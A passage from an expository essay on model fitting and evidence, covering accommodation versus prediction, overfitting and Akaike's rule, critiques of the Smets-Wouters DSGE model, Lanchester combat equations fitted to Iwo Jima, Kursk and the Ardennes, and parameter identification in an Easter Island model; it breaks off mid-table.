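Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues for the opposite view, starting from the fact that some scientists cheat. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to invent or improve the data that will confirm it, and may do so without realising, while one who collects data before there is a hypothesis to confirm has no such motive. Dellsén cites a survey of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating or altering data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

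To get from trust in the data to trust in the hypothesis, Dellsén uses Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } D)$$

Suppose a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true if the reported data are accurate and a 20% chance if they aren't. A reader who is 98% sure of the data should give the hypothesis a 69% chance, and a reader who is 90% sure should give it 65%. The gap is small with these invented figures, but it favours accommodation.

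Scientists have sometimes suspected that data were adjusted to fit a prediction. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of Mendel's data to agree with Mendel's expectations, and he suspected an assistant. Le Verrier can't have adjusted his observations of Mercury to fit Einstein's theory, because he published them decades before it.

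Dellsén thinks this advantage of accommodation can coexist with those of prediction, and that in most cases there is no obvious way to tell which is larger. For the valley, a rough comparison is possible. The archaeologists counted the house floors before anyone built a model, so they had no reason to favour overcutting, which makes the data more credible. But Dellsén also observes that an accommodating scientist can always get a fit honestly, by changing the hypothesis. Because the model has an adjustable cutting rate and an unexplained value for *m*, that is a much bigger worry here than forged house-floor counts.

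### A collapse fitted to its date

Mercury's orbit shows what it takes for one known case to be strong evidence. Nobody had used the orbit to set any number in Einstein's theory. The theory gave an exact answer, and Einstein's own earlier version had missed the observed value by more than half, so a wrong theory could fail the test. Rival explanations could match the observations only by adding something for the purpose, such as an unseen planet near the Sun or the extra digits Hall put in the exponent of Newton's law of gravity. The observations were decades old, and anyone could check the inputs. For these reasons, it hardly matters that the answer was already known.

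Suppose archaeologists know that the valley's population peaked in about year 250, and a modeller calibrates a model of the collapse by adjusting the cutting rate *h* until the model gives that date. Moving *h* from 0.1 to 0.4 moves the peak from year 350 to year 150. The model works in steps of 50 years, so it could have matched any of five dates. If the peak might have come at any of the ten dates from year 50 to year 500, and the model spreads its probability evenly over its five, the match gives a Bayes factor of 2. That is slightly more support than Giere would allow, but it is very weak evidence for overcutting.

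Once the date has been used to narrow *h*, however, other facts can provide a better test. The peak comes in year 250 only if *h* is between about 0.165 and 0.235, and across that range the peak population falls from about 1,610 to about 1,250. When *h* was free, matching the height of the peak multiplied the odds in the model's favour by only 1.7. With *h* tied to the date, the same match multiplies them by about 7, which would raise a 20% chance to about 64%. The house floors can provide this support even if archaeologists counted them long ago, as long as the modeller didn't also use them to choose *h* or anything else in the model.

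The woodland prediction is closer to the Mercury case. In the model, the population stops growing once the woodland share falls to *m*, so with *m* = 0.5 the woodland must pass the halfway mark in the 50 years before the peak, whatever the cutting rate. An epidemic could have struck with the woodland share at 90% or at 20%. If old pollen from the lake showed the woodland falling through one half just before the population did, that would be good evidence for overcutting, even if the pollen analysis were 30 years older than the model. But *m* has to come from something other than the pollen, such as the amount of woodland a household needed to feed itself. If the modeller chose the unexplained 0.5 after reading the pollen report, the match is no better evidence than the one Hall got by choosing the last two digits of his exponent.

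## How overfitting to one episode works

Asaph Hall tuned the exponent in Newton's law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit, but the tuned law gave the wrong motion for the Moon. Hall's measurements were precise, whereas data from house floors, parish counts and national accounts are full of errors and chance variation, and a model tuned to such data will partly fit both. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how many parameters the modeller tunes, how far neighbouring data points share the same errors and chance variation, and how much one episode differs from the next. The usual corrections account only for the number of parameters.

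### What each free parameter costs

Suppose someone takes *n* independent measurements of a fixed quantity, each with a random error of variance σ² (the average squared error). The simplest fit is one number, the average of the measurements. If the errors in this sample are mostly positive, the average will be slightly too high. It will also be closer overall to these measurements than the true value is, so the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the average, will tend to be smaller than the real errors. The expected average squared residual is σ²(1 − 1/*n*). A new measurement has its own independent error, so its expected squared distance from the average is σ²(1 + 1/*n*).

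Least squares is the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. In a linear equation, every further parameter chosen this way has the same effect again. With *k* free parameters,

$$\text{in-sample error} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{error on fresh data} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Even if an equation has the right form, fitting its six parameters to 30 points gives an in-sample error of 0.8σ² and an error on fresh data of 1.2σ². The error on fresh data is 50% higher.

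"Fresh data" here means new measurements at the same inputs, such as a second count of the same houses at the same dates. Forecasters usually care about new inputs. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) worked out the additional error for new inputs drawn from the same normal distribution as the old ones. If the equation has the right form, the total error is σ²(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), or 1.26σ² for 30 points and six parameters. The table gives the errors for 30 points as multiples of σ².

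| Free parameters | In-sample | Fresh data, same inputs | Fresh data, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.07 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 7.25 |

Increasing the number of parameters from six to 25 cuts the in-sample error to about a fifth of its original size but makes the error at new inputs nearly six times as large.

Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, under least squares, an equation's wrong form can cause more error at new inputs than at the old ones, and the in-sample error doesn't include the extra error. In their simulations, the added error from new inputs was also well above the formula's value when the inputs had occasional extreme values, as historical data often do.

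The valley model has one free parameter, *h*, and five population estimates, so *k*/*n* is one fifth, the same as for six parameters and 30 points. The figures of 0.8σ² and 1.2σ² are only a rough guide here because the model isn't linear in *h*. If the modeller also tuned *m* without saying so, the figures become 0.6σ² and 1.4σ². For the polynomial with five coefficients, they are zero and 2σ². The 2σ² applies only to a recount at the same five dates, not to a new input such as year 600, where the polynomial gave 2,650 people.

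### Akaike's correction

When the size of the gap is known, a modeller can allow for it. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a general way of doing so in 1974. It uses the likelihood *L*, which is the probability of the observed data under the model with its best parameter values. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the rule in a simple form: choose the model with the highest value of

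$$\log L - k$$

The deduction is exactly one per parameter because of the same gap between in-sample and fresh-data error. If the errors are normal and their variance is known, log *L* is a constant minus the sum of squared residuals divided by 2σ². For 30 points and six parameters, the expected sum is 24σ² in-sample and 36σ² on fresh data. These sums contribute −12 and −18 to log *L*, so the in-sample figure is too high by six on average, which is the number of parameters.

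Norton compares a straight line, which has two coefficients, with a fifth-degree curve, which has six. The curve always fits at least as well, because a straight line is one of the shapes it can take. Under Akaike's rule, the curve is the better choice only if it raises log *L* by more than four, which means making the data more than 55 times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober had this kind of score in mind when they compared Penny's theory with Annie's.

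The rule depends on some strong assumptions. According to Norton, the main one is that the model can represent the process that produced the data. This is a problem when two rival models have no hypotheses in common, because the assumption must be false for at least one of them. The sample also has to be large, although a modified version of the rule exists for small samples with many parameters. Norton argues that philosophers have read too much into the rule. In his view, it doesn't show that simple theories are more likely to be true in general, because its derivation relies on assumptions about how the data arose and doesn't hold where they fail.

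Akaike's rule aims at good average performance on new data, meaning all the datasets that the same process might have produced. This definition is the rule's most important limitation for a historical model. For the valley, the new data would come from other counts of the house floors or other runs of weather, with *r*, *h* and *m* unchanged. They wouldn't include data from a neighbouring valley where people cut wood at a different rate.

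### Thirty points that are worth about two

The formulas also assume that errors at different points are independent, but in a historical record they often aren't. A drought affects many later counts, and an archaeologist who assumes too many people per house will overestimate the population at every date.

Suppose the correlation between successive errors is 0.9, and that it fades steadily with distance, to 0.81 at two steps and 0.35 at ten. The average of *n* such points then has the variance

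$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{n}\right)0.9^{\,j}\right]$$

With independent errors the bracket would equal 1. For 30 points with this correlation it is about 13.3, so the points carry as much information about the mean as 30/13.3, or 2.3, independent points. This is the effective sample size. A common shortcut for long series multiplies *n* by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbours, and gives 1.6. The shortcut slightly underestimates the effective sample size for a series this short, but both results are close to two.

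If the errors in the parish clerk's 500 annual counts had a correlation of 0.99 from one year to the next, the counts would give about as much information as three independent counts.

Correlation between successive data points makes overfitting much worse. With 30 independent points, fitting a single average gives a mean squared error of 0.97σ² in sample and 1.03σ² on fresh data. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive points, the in-sample error falls to 0.56σ², and the error on a separate run of the same process rises to 1.44σ². The gap between the two errors is then wider with one parameter than it would be with six parameters and independent points. A modeller who calculates the likelihood as if the points were independent would need to deduct about 13 from the log-likelihood for that one parameter, whereas Akaike's rule deducts one.

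Statisticians should include the correlation in the likelihood, which makes the rule's assumptions more reasonable and the calculation match the evidence. But the record still contains only about as much information on the mean as two independent points would.

The correlation between the errors (the departures from the model) matters here, not the correlation in the population series itself. A model that reproduces the slow rise and fall of a population may leave nearly independent errors. The valley's residuals switch sign from each date to the next, which is mildly reassuring, but five residuals can't show much. They also can't rule out an error that all the dates share. If the archaeologists assumed too many people per house throughout, every population estimate is too high, and the modeller will have hidden part of the mistake by choosing a lower value of *h*.

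### When the next episode has a different parameter

Even if a modeller has estimated a parameter almost perfectly for one episode, they forecast another episode by using that estimate in place of the new episode's own value, which nobody knows yet.

Let the parameter vary from episode to episode around some average, with variance τ², and let *v* be the variance of the estimation error in the first episode. The forecaster's error in the parameter then has three sources. The first episode may have been unusual, the new one may be unusual, and the estimate may be off. If these are unrelated, their variances add up:

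$$\text{variance of the error for a new episode} = \tau^2 + \tau^2 + v = 2\tau^2 + v$$

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the modeller reports a standard error of 0.01, so *v* is 0.0001. The variance of the error is then 2 × 0.09 + 0.0001 = 0.1801. Its square root, the typical size of the error, is about 0.42, more than 40 times the reported standard error. With a perfect record of the first episode, *v* would be zero, but the typical error would still be about 0.42.

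Suppose the parameter is the logarithm of the valley's cutting rate *h*, which the modeller has estimated at 0.2. A standard error of 0.01 then means that *h* is known to within about 1%. If 400 people settle a second valley with the same values of *r* and *m*, a forecaster who uses only the reported standard error will predict a peak population between about 1,410 and 1,430. But an error of 0.42 in the logarithm means that *h* could easily be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.31, which puts the peak between about 1,080 and 1,940 and its date between year 200 and year 300, and the actual peak would still fall outside these ranges about one time in three.

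The forecaster can't work out the wider range from the first valley's record, because τ² measures the spread between episodes and the record covers only one. If *h* changed from century to century within the valley, those changes would give some indication of how much cutting rates vary. They would probably understate the spread between episodes, though, because people living in the same valley in successive centuries have the same soil and much the same tools and customs.

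With a second case, the modeller can estimate τ, but too imprecisely for the estimate to be useful. Even if the modeller knew *h* exactly in both valleys and the logarithms were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from under half the estimate to about 32 times the estimate. With ten valleys, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Averaging ten valleys reduces the typical forecast error only from 0.42 to 0.31, and more cases cannot bring it below 0.3 unless the forecaster also learns why the valleys differ. The main benefit of the extra valleys is that the forecaster finds out how large the error is, which is also why the most direct test is to leave out whole cases and try to predict them.

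Someone with only one case has to estimate τ from other evidence, such as records of how much firewood other farming societies burned. Those records would be imperfect substitutes, but leaving τ out of the calculation means assuming it is zero.

### Very large neural networks

Very large neural networks are a well-known exception to the usual advice about free parameters. They can fit noisy training data exactly, and *What is overfitting?*, an abstract on the philosophy of machine learning, quotes Mikhail Belkin's observation that a model that does this will not necessarily predict badly. The number of parameters in these networks is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform. The abstract suggests that this seems paradoxical only if overfitting is defined as a complicated model doing worse than a simpler one. Many people instead define it as a large gap between training error and test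 error.

This doesn't solve the problem for a model fitted to one case. The good predictions are for new examples from the same source as the training data, which usually cont
ains a very large number of examples. A network trained on 500 annual counts from one valley might predict the 501st quite well. But its training data would contain only one valley's cutting rate, so the 2τ² term in the error for another valley would be as large as before.

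### Tests of a standard macroeconomic model

Models of a national economy have similar problems, because they are usually fitted to a few decades of one country's history. Central banks widely use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent households and firms that plan ahead, a central bank that sets interest rates, and random shocks that affect them all. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a standard version for the United States in 2007. Supporters value these models because the parameters are supposed to represent lasting features of the economy, and rarely defend them as forecasting tools.

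In 2022 two statisticians, Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi, published two tests of the Smets-Wouters model. In one, a simulation, they fitted the model to real data, used it to generate artificial data, and then estimated the parameters again from the artificial data to see whether they would recover the original values. This test strongly favours the model, because the artificial data come from the model itself and its parameters never change. They reported that forecasts stopped improving once the artificial record was about 100 years long. Some parameter estimates settled at the wrong values even with more than 250 years of data. The estimated response of working hours to wages, for instance, was about 93% too low.

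In the swapping test, McDonald and Shalizi gave the model real data with the wrong labels. The model takes seven series: hours worked, the interest rate, inflation, output, consumption, investment and wages. They fitted it to the correct arrangement and to all 5,039 incorrect ones, such as those that labeled wages as output. They used 200 quarters for fitting and the remaining 51 for testing.

*Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* (Shalizi, writing as CRS, 2022) explains that swapping two series in a purely statistical model just swaps their coefficients and leaves the fit unchanged. In a structural model, each variable has its own role, so swapping the labels should make the fit much worse, as it would in a predator-prey model if someone entered the hares as predators and the lynxes as prey.

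Using a wrong arrangement often did little or no damage. About 38% of the wrong arrangements forecast the held-back quarters better than the correct one, judged by the average percentage change in squared error. The share was 51% on a measure that scales each series by its variance, but only 8% on a measure based on likelihood. On the data used for fitting, no wrong arrangement scored better than the correct one, though 19% came within 10% of its score. The correct labels therefore made some difference, mostly to the in-sample fit.

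An economist welcomed these findings in Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022), and later added that other researchers seem to have run similar simulation tests before. Users of Dynare, a program for solving and estimating such models, were less impressed in a forum thread named after the paper, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One said it was already fairly well known that some parameters can't be estimated from the data. Another didn't trust the paper at all, because similar simulations had worked in a 2012 *Econometrica* study.

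The most damaging reply came from Joshua Brault, an economist at the Bank of Canada. According to Carleton University's *Carleton Ph D Alumnus Joshua Brault Stirs Up Econ Twitter*, Brault tried to replicate McDonald and Shalizi's results, got very different ones, and then found errors in the original code. The blog himaginary (2022) reproduces his explanation that the code multiplied each random shock by its standard deviation twice when generating the artificial data. A shock that should have had a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore had one of 0.25, and the data varied far too little. The estimated standard deviations were close to the squares of the intended values, so the estimation had recovered the shocks actually in the data, but McDonald and Shalizi had counted this as a failure. Brault also found that the code used one number for two different parameters, though he didn't know how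 much that mattered.

In December 2022 Shalizi acknowledged "small but real bugs" that affected all the paper's numerical results, and promised to rerun everything. As of July 2026 the post still had no new results. Shalizi expected the general pattern to survive, because an older and simpler DSGE model had behaved the same way with standard software, but conceded that readers might reasonably be less confident. The double scaling affected only the artificial data, so it doesn't obviously undermine the swapping test. But the mistaken parameter is in the code that solves the model, which both tests rely on. Until someone publishes corrected figures, the percentages above are weak evidence.

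Beltran and Draper (2016), in *Estimating Dynamic Macroeconomic Models*, used simulated data to test an older Smets-Wouters model of the euro area, which has 32 parameters. They generated 2,000 artificial datasets of 118 quarters, the length of the original record, and estimated the parameters from each. For 13 of the 32, the typical estimate was off by 10% or more. When they repeated this with 1,000 quarters, most of the errors shrank by 60 to 83%, but the estimates of two parameters that describe shocks to the central bank's inflation target barely improved.

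Centuries of data would therefore help considerably with that model, although McDonald and Shalizi reported otherwise for its successor. Nobody has that much data, and on a record of about 30 years the typical error was 13% for people's aversion to risk and 32% for the cost of running machinery harder. These errors arose in artificial economies that followed the model exactly and had fixed parameters, so differences between episodes (τ²) did not contribute to them.

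In *Testing for Spurious Dynamics in Structural Models with Applications to Monetary Policy*, Dmitriev and Atolia (2021) devised their own nonsense-data test, using the same 2007 model that McDonald and Shalizi later chose. They generated artificial series that moved much like the real ones, except that the interest rate had no effect on anything else. The model estimated from these data still implied that monetary policy strongly affects output and inflation, and Dmitriev and Atolia couldn't distinguish this result from the one for real data. A simple statistical model with three variables correctly estimated the effect as about zero, on average, over 300 artificial datasets.

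Their explanation is that monetary policy can be weak in the Smets-Wouters model only if prices adjust freely. Prices are fairly stable in both the actual and the artificial data, so the model implies that monetary policy has a strong effect whether or not it does. This conclusion came from the model's equations and hardly depended on the interest-rate data, so it isn't a case of overfitting. But an economist who looked only at how well the model matched the record would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

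## A worked case: combat equations fitted to Iwo Jima and tried on other battles

The best-known model of combat has two parameters, compared with dozens in the Smets-Wouters model. During the First World War, the British engineer F. W. Lanchester wrote equations for how quickly two armies wear each other down. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that one version closely matched the American losses on Iwo Jima. Military modellers have since widely used that version as the default for large modern battles. Researchers have also fitted the same equations to several other battles.

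### Lanchester's laws

Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of troops on the two sides. In Lanchester's square law, each side's losses depend on the size of the enemy force:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,x$$

Here *a* is the number of *x*'s troops that one enemy soldier puts out of action per day, and *b* is the same for the other side. Lanchester meant the law for modern combat, in which many soldiers can aim at one target. If neither side gets reinforcements, *bx*² − *ay*² stays constant. The squared terms give the law its name. They also mean that an army twice as large is evenly matched with one whose soldiers are four times as effective.

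In the linear law, losses depend on the sizes of both forces, so the right-hand sides become −*axy* and −*bxy*. This suits fire into an area where the enemy is hidden, because more shots hit when the area is crowded. In the logarithmic law, the right-hand sides are −*ax* and −*by*, so a side's losses depend only on its own size. Lanchester didn't propose this law, and it describes disease or desertion better than gunfire, but later researchers found that it matched some battle records.

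Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a general form that covers all three:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,x^q\,y^p, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,y^q\,x^p$$

The square law has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the linear law has *p* = *q* = 1, and the logarithmic law has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. If both exponents are zero, daily losses are constant, whatever the size of either army.

### Engel's calculation

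*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested the square law with an extra term for American reinforcements. The test required daily figures for American landings and losses, but only the starting and final numbers of Japanese troops. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the calculation with the same data.

The Americans started with 54,000 troops and landed another 6,000 on day 3 and 13,000 on day 6. Over 36 days they lost about 20,900 killed, wounded or missing. The Japanese had 21,500 troops, no reinforcements, and practically nobody left at the end. Adding up the American force on each day gives about 2.03 million troop-days, so

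$$b = \frac{21{,}500}{2{,}030{,}000} \approx 0.0106$$

Engel then used this *b* to calculate how many Japanese troops were left each day, which nobody had recorded. These daily numbers add up to about 373,000 troop-days over the first 29 days, during which the Americans lost about 20,300 men. Dividing the American losses by the Japanese troop-days gives *a* = 0.0544. Engel stopped at 29 days because the Americans had declared the island secure by then, and he felt the fighting afterwards was different.

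Engel judged by eye that the resulting curve fit well, and it does. The modelled American force stays within about 800 men of the recorded one, which varied between 51,000 and 66,000. Engel calculated both numbers from totals rather than tuning them to the shape of the curve. Those totals largely determine where the curve ends, while the square law determines its path up to that point. The match is therefore better evidence than a fit in which the modeller adjusts everything until the curve matches the data.

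Robert Samz re-examined the records in 1972, using a different account of when the first troops landed. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* reports that the equations also fitted the revised data closely. This is reassuring about Engel's data, but it doesn't show whether the equations fit other battles. It also suggests that the test isn't very sensitive, since changing the landing times made no real difference to the fit.

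### Other laws, other battles on the same island

Stymfal then fitted the other laws to Iwo Jima, simulating more than 3.2 billion battles with different parameter values. Engel's coefficients gave an R-squared of 0.9937, and the best square-law fit gave 0.9944. The logarithmic law reached 0.9414 and the linear law 0.9027. When the exponents could vary, the best fit (*p* = 1.05, *q* = 0) gave 0.9946, but a wide range of exponents gave values above 0.99.

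Stymfal's explanation is that only one side has a daily record. A law has to match the American curve, but the Japanese force can shrink in any way that starts at 21,500 and ends near zero. In the best logarithmic law, *b* is 0.516, so the garrison loses about half its remaining men every day and has fewer than 200 left by day 7. Yet the Americans keep losing between 540 and 740 men a day for another four weeks. The R-squared doesn't reflect this discrepancy because its calculation uses only American numbers.

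The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective each side's soldiers were. Under the square law, *a*/*b* is about 5, so each Japanese soldier caused about five times as many casualties per day as each American. Under the linear law, *a*/*b* is about 1, so the two sides were about equally effective.

Both ratios follow almost directly from the totals. In the linear law the two loss rates contain the same product *xy*, so *a*/*b* has to equal the ratio of total losses, and each side lost about 21,000 men. The square law instead divides each side's losses by the number of enemy troop-days. Since the losses were about equal, *a*/*b* comes out close to the ratio of American to Japanese troop-days, which was a little over 5. A historian who wants to know whether the defenders fought better than the attackers gets an answer that depends on the equation, and the data can't fully settle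 which equation is right. (Many models have this problem of identification.)

### Why every law scored above 0.9

R-squared for the valley was the share of the variation that the model reproduced. Stymfal instead used the square of the correlation between the modelled and actual force, which shows only how closely the two curves rise and fall together. A model that was 5,000 men too low every day would score a perfect 1. The best linear law has roughly this fault, with an American force about 5,500 men too low on day 8.

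Stymfal also compared running totals of the Americans still in action each day. Each total includes all earlier losses, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Engel's model gives 1,138 American losses on day 2, when there were 1,894, and 1,013 on day 6, when there were 594. Most of this error doesn't show in the totals. The largest changes in the totals come from the two landings, which are inputs to every model.

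Stymfal's thesis includes the daily figures, so readers can recalculate the fits. The table uses the same coefficients and adds a model with constant losses of 580 men a day.

| Model | Squared correlation, running totals | Share of variation, running totals | Share of variation, daily losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law (Engel) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Logarithmic law | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Linear law | 0.90 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
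| Constant losses | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant-loss model takes no account of either army, yet it scores 0.91 on Stymfal's measure, slightly more than the linear law. It scores zero on daily losses, as does any model that predicts only the average. A negative score means the average predicts daily losses better than the model does.

These figures slightly understate how well the linear law fits, because Stymfal chose its coefficients to maximise the correlation. Choosing *a* to match the daily losses instead would raise its last figure to roughly 0.4. The square law still fits much better, and by a much wider margin than in Stymfal's figures. American losses fell from over 1,000 a day to about 100 as the garrison shrank, as the square law implies but the logarithmic law does not.

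Lanchester's assumption that *a* is constant during a battle looks less secure. When Stymfal calculated *a* separately for each day, it varied a lot. It also tended to fall over the full 36 days, but the trend over the first 29 was far too weak to distinguish from chance, so Engel may have been right to treat the last week as a different kind of fighting.

### Inchon–Seoul and the Ardennes

Engel thought such analyses would become more valuable if people repeated them often enough to draw general conclusions. Repeating them took a long time because daily records of both armies are very rare.

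Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. With constant coefficients, the law didn't fit the campaign as a whole. It fitted acceptably when they divided the campaign into three battles, with new coefficients every six or seven days. But a model that assumed constant daily casualties within each battle fitted just as well, so the square law didn't improve the fit. They concluded that the law "cannot be regarded as a proven attrition algorithm for warfare", though they didn't consider it disproved either.

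In the same year Bracken fitted the general form to the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, in which the Germans attacked the Allies in Belgium and Luxembourg. To get a single number for each army, he counted a tank as 20 soldiers, an armoured personnel carrier as 5 and an artillery piece as 40. He found that the linear law fitted the ten days of the campaign he used.

Ronald Fricker then used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties and estimated the parameters by a different method. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Fricker preferred an equation closer to the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers. Hartley separately studied 32 days of the campaign and favoured a mixture of the logarithmic and linear laws.

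Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why one campaign had produced three different laws. Many combinations of exponents fit about equally well, so small differences in method or in the choice of days can move the best fit a long way. None of the three basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently did better than the others. They advise modellers that the choice of law doesn't matter, since all of them give about the same result with the right coefficients. A modeller can fit those coefficients to a past battle, but a planner doesn't have them for the next one.

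Fitting more parameters can improve the fit to the Ardennes. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) let a program choose the weights of the weapons as well as the exponents, and R-squared rose to 0.69. In the resulting model, an armoured personnel carrier is worth 197 soldiers and an artillery piece is worth six. The exponent on a side's own strength is about −4, so doubling an army would cut its losses by about 94%. Dinges fitted seven free parameters to ten days of data for each side, and recognised that the weights made little sense.

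### Kursk

The battle of Kursk, between German and Soviet forces in July 1943, has the most detailed record. Dinges used 14 days of data and sorted the troops in three ways: all combat units, units in contact with the enemy, and units fighting on a given day. The table gives R-squared for each law with Bracken's weights.

| Units counted | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
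| In contact | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fighting | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Dinges calculated these figures as the share of variation in both sides' daily losses that the equations reproduced, so they are not comparable with Stymfal's 0.99. The closest Iwo Jima figure is the square law's 0.68 for daily losses, although it covers only one army. The square law still did much worse at Kursk, where it scored 0.22.

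If every tank and gun counts as one soldier, the linear law's R-squared for the fighting units rises to 0.62, the best result in the thesis for Kursk. Dinges took this as good support for the linear law. But the number of troops fighting on a given day partly measures how much fighting there was. On day 9, when the Soviets had their heaviest losses, their fighting strength was about 275,000 using Bracken's weights. On day 14, when they lost fewer than 600, it was about 42,000. Total Soviet strength fell only from 480,000 to 461,000 between those days. Someone forecasting the battle would have known roughly how many troops each side had, but not how many would be fighting on day 9.

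Lucas and Dinges continued this work in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) by dividing the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. Summarising the outcome in *Putting the art before the force* (2010), Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce report that R-squared rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, but that using the average losses in each phase also gave 0.8. As at Inchon–Seoul, in a different war, knowing which phase the battle was in improved the fit a great deal, and knowing the numbers of troops added little.

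Pincombe and colleagues also ran their own test on the Kursk data, and the result contradicts Dinges. As the Soviets' troop numbers grow relative to the Germans', the ratio of Soviet to German losses should stay constant under the linear law, fall under the square law and rise under the logarithmic law. The ratio rose, with a correlation of 0.70, so they concluded that the data support only the logarithmic law.

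They found this hard to believe as an account of how soldiers die, since it means that losses don't depend on the enemy. The analyst L. R. Speight suggested that commanders send more troops where they expect more losses, so the expected losses determine the troop numbers rather than the reverse. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They did find that Soviet losses had a correlation of 0.89 with the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day multiplied by the number of Soviet troops. But from day 4 onwards, the amount of ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to the number of German troops. The number of soldiers, which Lanchester's equations use to stand for the amount of shooting, was therefore a poor measure of it at Kursk.

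### The case for the square law

Christopher Lawrence, a military historian whose organisation built the Ardennes and Kursk databases, thinks the matter is closed. In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, he lists nine tests since 1975 and says that none could establish the square law for ground combat. Seven of them used only Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so the tests cover fewer separate cases than their number suggests. The other two were Hartley and Helmbold's study and Janice Fain's analysis of 60 Second World War engagements, which is the broadest of the nine. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports that the ratio of the two forces poorly predicted who won, both in Fain's engagements and in an older collection of battles.

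Defenders of the law can reply that battles differ in kind. Iwo Jima was a fight to the death on a small island, with no change of attacker and no large manoeuvres, and Stymfal calls this type of battle extremely rare. Bracken expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law where a campaign is a collection of small engagements. Chance also matters, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) uses random effects to explain the gap between Lanchester simulations and the record of particular battles.

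The reply is reasonable and consistent with the square law's clearly better fit at Iwo Jima, but it needs a rule for classifying a battle before anyone looks at the losses. The studies of Kursk and the Ardennes picked the law after fitting several, which makes the choice of law one more free parameter.

A planner would still need the coefficients. Suppose he had applied Engel's to Kursk, giving the attackers the American figure of 0.0106 and the defenders the Japanese figure of 0.0544. In the seven days when the Germans were attacking, their fighting units had about 1.99 million troop-days on Bracken's weights, and the Soviets' had 1.22 million. The square law then predicts about 21,000 Soviet and 66,000 German losses. The actual losses, on the same weights, were about 81,000 and 42,000, so the forecast is wrong about which side lost more. Swapping the coefficients gives 108,000 Soviet and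 13,000 German losses, which gets the order right but puts German losses at less than a third of the real number. The planner couldn't have known from the Iwo Jima fit, even though it was nearly perfect, how far off the coefficients would be at Kursk.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) estimates its parameter from the current battle instead of borrowing coefficients from old ones. It uses all the fighting so far, or only the last two or three days, to predict the next day's strength. Predicting the next day is a more demanding test than fitting a whole battle at once, but the method needs several days of losses first, so it can't forecast a battle that hasn't started.

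## Parameters the historical record does not determine

Estimates of how well each side fought at Iwo Jima depended on which law the analyst chose. The same ambiguity can arise even when analysts use the same equations. A model's parameters are identified if the data single out one set of values. If they are not identified, several sets of values fit the past equally well. This is a problem when those sets give different predictions, as they often do.

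Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island has an exact case of this. With *S* for the stock of forest and soil, *L* for the population and time in decades, the model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right) - \alpha\beta L S, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = L\,(\phi\alpha\beta S - \sigma)$$

Here *K* is the largest possible stock and *r* is its regrowth rate. Without the resource the population would shrink at the rate σ, and φ measures how strongly food raises population growth. The other two parameters are α, a person's productivity while harvesting, and β, the share of labour that goes into harvesting. They appear only as the product αβ, so doubling α and halving β gives the same population and the same forest in every year. Even a perfect annual census and pollen record therefore couldn't separate them.

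They matter separately as soon as something changes one of them. Suppose the islanders agree that no more than 30% of anyone's labour may go into harvesting. In the long run the population settles at

$$L^* = \frac{r}{\alpha\beta}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\phi\alpha\beta K}\right)$$

or dies out if this is negative. The table uses Brander and Taylor's values for the other parameters. All three rows have exactly the same past.

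| α | β before the rule | β after the rule | Long-run population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4,792 |
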